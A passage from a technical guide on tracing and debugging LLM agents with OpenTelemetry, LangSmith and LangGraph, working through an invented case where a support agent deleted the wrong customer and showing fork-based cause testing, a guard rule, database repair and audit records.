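A company that uses several frameworks gets traces in several formats. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, offers a common one. It divides a run into spans, each of which covers one operation and can contain others. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names of the operations and their details. The deletion in the Meyer run might look like this:

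```
invoke_agent support-agent
    chat support-model
        gen_ai.request.temperature    0.7
        gen_ai.input.messages         the messages given to the model
    execute_tool delete_customer
        gen_ai.tool.call.id           c-0931
        gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"id": 17}
```

At the end of 2025 these conventions still had the status "Development", so the names they defined could change, and programs that searched for those names might need updating. The conventions also made recording messages and arguments optional, because these can contain private data. A trace could therefore follow the conventions and still lack the two entries a developer most needs here, the model's input and the number 17.

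Products that use OpenTelemetry differ in whether they record prompts and replies by default. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* (2026) describes an add-on for OpenAI's SDK that records both by default and lets developers switch this off. Before relying on any of these tools, a developer should open one trace and check that it contains the full input. The developer will probably have to add their own entries to record the origin of an argument, the rule behind a refusal or the number of the transaction that an undo reversed.

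LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix are products for storing and reading such traces. LangSmith comes from LangChain. Langfuse and Phoenix also have versions that a company can run on its own computers. All three products display a run as a tree of steps, let developers search across many runs, and store the scores that people or models have given each run. This helps developers who would otherwise read a run from a single text file.

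Developers can also use these products to open a recorded model call, edit the input and send it to the model again. This is a convenient way to run the removal test, as long as the developer repeats the call enough times with each version of the input.

To rerun the rest of an agent's run from a checkpoint, a product needs the agent's program and its saved states. LangSmith can do this for LangGraph agents that run on its server. According to LangChain, continuing from a checkpoint there always creates a new branch in the history, even if the developer changed nothing.

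### Claims to explain why

According to some of the documentation, these tools give insight into the agent's decisions. LangChain recommends a checkpoint viewer to give developers "complete visibility into what the agent knew and decided". An older LangChain page, from August 2025, lists "Understand reasoning" first among the uses of time travel and describes it as analysing the steps that led to a good result.

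The viewer displays the saved state. For the Meyer run, this would contain the search result, with customer 17 above customer 71, and the model's note of the number 17. Nothing in the state shows that the order of the list produced the choice. Even describing the state as "what the agent knew" could overstate it, since the state may contain data that the node never passed to the model.

OpenAI is more careful and recommends its traces for debugging a run and understanding what happened. A trace can do that.

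None of the recording features described here measures how much a factor contributed to an action or uses measurements from inside the model. Developers can only infer a reason from the order of events and whatever reasoning the model wrote. LangGraph's forks and the editors in tracing products are more promising because they let developers change a factor and observe the result, but developers have to design the test themselves.

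### The Meyer run in LangGraph

*Fork and write the handoff note*, a tutorial from the database company Aerospike, shows how to correct a mistaken run in LangGraph. A customer wants a replacement, but the agent has started on a refund. The developer looks through a table of checkpoints and picks the one where the agent had identified the order but not yet decided what to do. Forking from there keeps the order number, so the customer doesn't have to give it again. The refund branch stays available for writing a note to whoever takes over the case. If the shop had already paid the refund, however, someone would have to deal with the money separately.

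The Meyer run needs that extra work because the agent has deleted 42 orders and customer 17. Suppose the agent runs on LangGraph with a checkpoint before every step and a full trace. The details below are invented, as before.

1. Finding the step. The developer reads the trace from the end and finds the deletion at step 9, then the note of customer 17 at step 4. LangGraph lists the saved checkpoints on request. The developer picks the one just before step 4 by hand.

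2. Testing the cause. The developer suspects the order of the search results. To avoid another deletion, the developer sets a breakpoint so that each test run stops before any tool is called, then forks from the checkpoint 20 times with the original list and 20 times with the list reversed. LangGraph runs the forks, but the developer writes the loop and counts the answers. There is a pitfall in the fork itself. LangGraph applies a change through the graph's own rules for updating its state, and for messages the usual rule is to add new ones to the old. The reversed list must have the same message identifier as the original, or the model will receive both lists. With the results from the earlier example, the model picks 17 in 18 of the 20 original cases and in 3 of the 20 reversed ones.

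3. Writing a rule. The developer changes the search tool so that it asks for more details when several customers match. This addresses the cause, but another mistake could lead to the same deletion, so the developer also adds a check before the tool runs:

```
def run_tool(call, state):
    if call.name == "delete_customer":
        record = customers.get(call.args["id"])
        if record is None or record.email != state["requested_email"]:
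            log(call.id, verdict="refused", rule=12)
            return "Refused by rule 12: the e-mail address doesn't match."
    return execute(call)
```

The address must come from the customer's request and not from the model, so the developer also has to write the code that copies it into the state. The rule blocks the deletion of customer 17 and allows the deletion of customer 71 when run on the recorded data. The developer should also test it on a few hundred earlier deletions to see how many proper ones it would have blocked. Those would probably be requests from customers who wrote from a new address.

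4. Repairing the database. LangGraph plays no part in this. The trace gives the number of the transaction, 88213. The developer loads a backup from just before it into a separate database and copies the missing rows back, first the customer and then the orders that refer to it. Then someone has to find out whether anyone acted on the deletion. If the warehouse cancelled two parcels because their orders had disappeared, it has to send them after all.

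5. Finishing the task. Jana Meyer's account is still open. The developer forks once more from the checkpoint before step 4, adds a note that the e-mail address must match, and removes the breakpoint. LangGraph now runs the later steps again with the real tools. Before starting, the developer checks the trace for other effects after step 4. There are none in this run. If the agent had written to Jana Meyer at step 10 to confirm that her account was closed, the new run would write to her a second time, and the developer would have to skip that node as in the example with Bob's payment.

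6. Connecting the records. LangGraph keeps both branches of the run. The developer writes down how they relate to the database and to the new rule:

```
failed run     thread 5501, error at step 4
harmful call   c-0931, transaction 88213
cause          order of search results: 18 of 20 against 3 of 20
new rule       rule 12, in force since 26 November, 14:10
repair         transaction 88340: 1 customer and 42 orders restored
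new run        thread 5501, second branch, deleted customer 71
```

The record takes a few minutes to write and is easy to skip once the account is closed. Without it, an auditor would find in the database only that 43 rows disappeared and came back under two unrelated transaction numbers. The agent's history wouldn't help either, because the second branch begins before the deletion and doesn't mention customer 17's lost orders.
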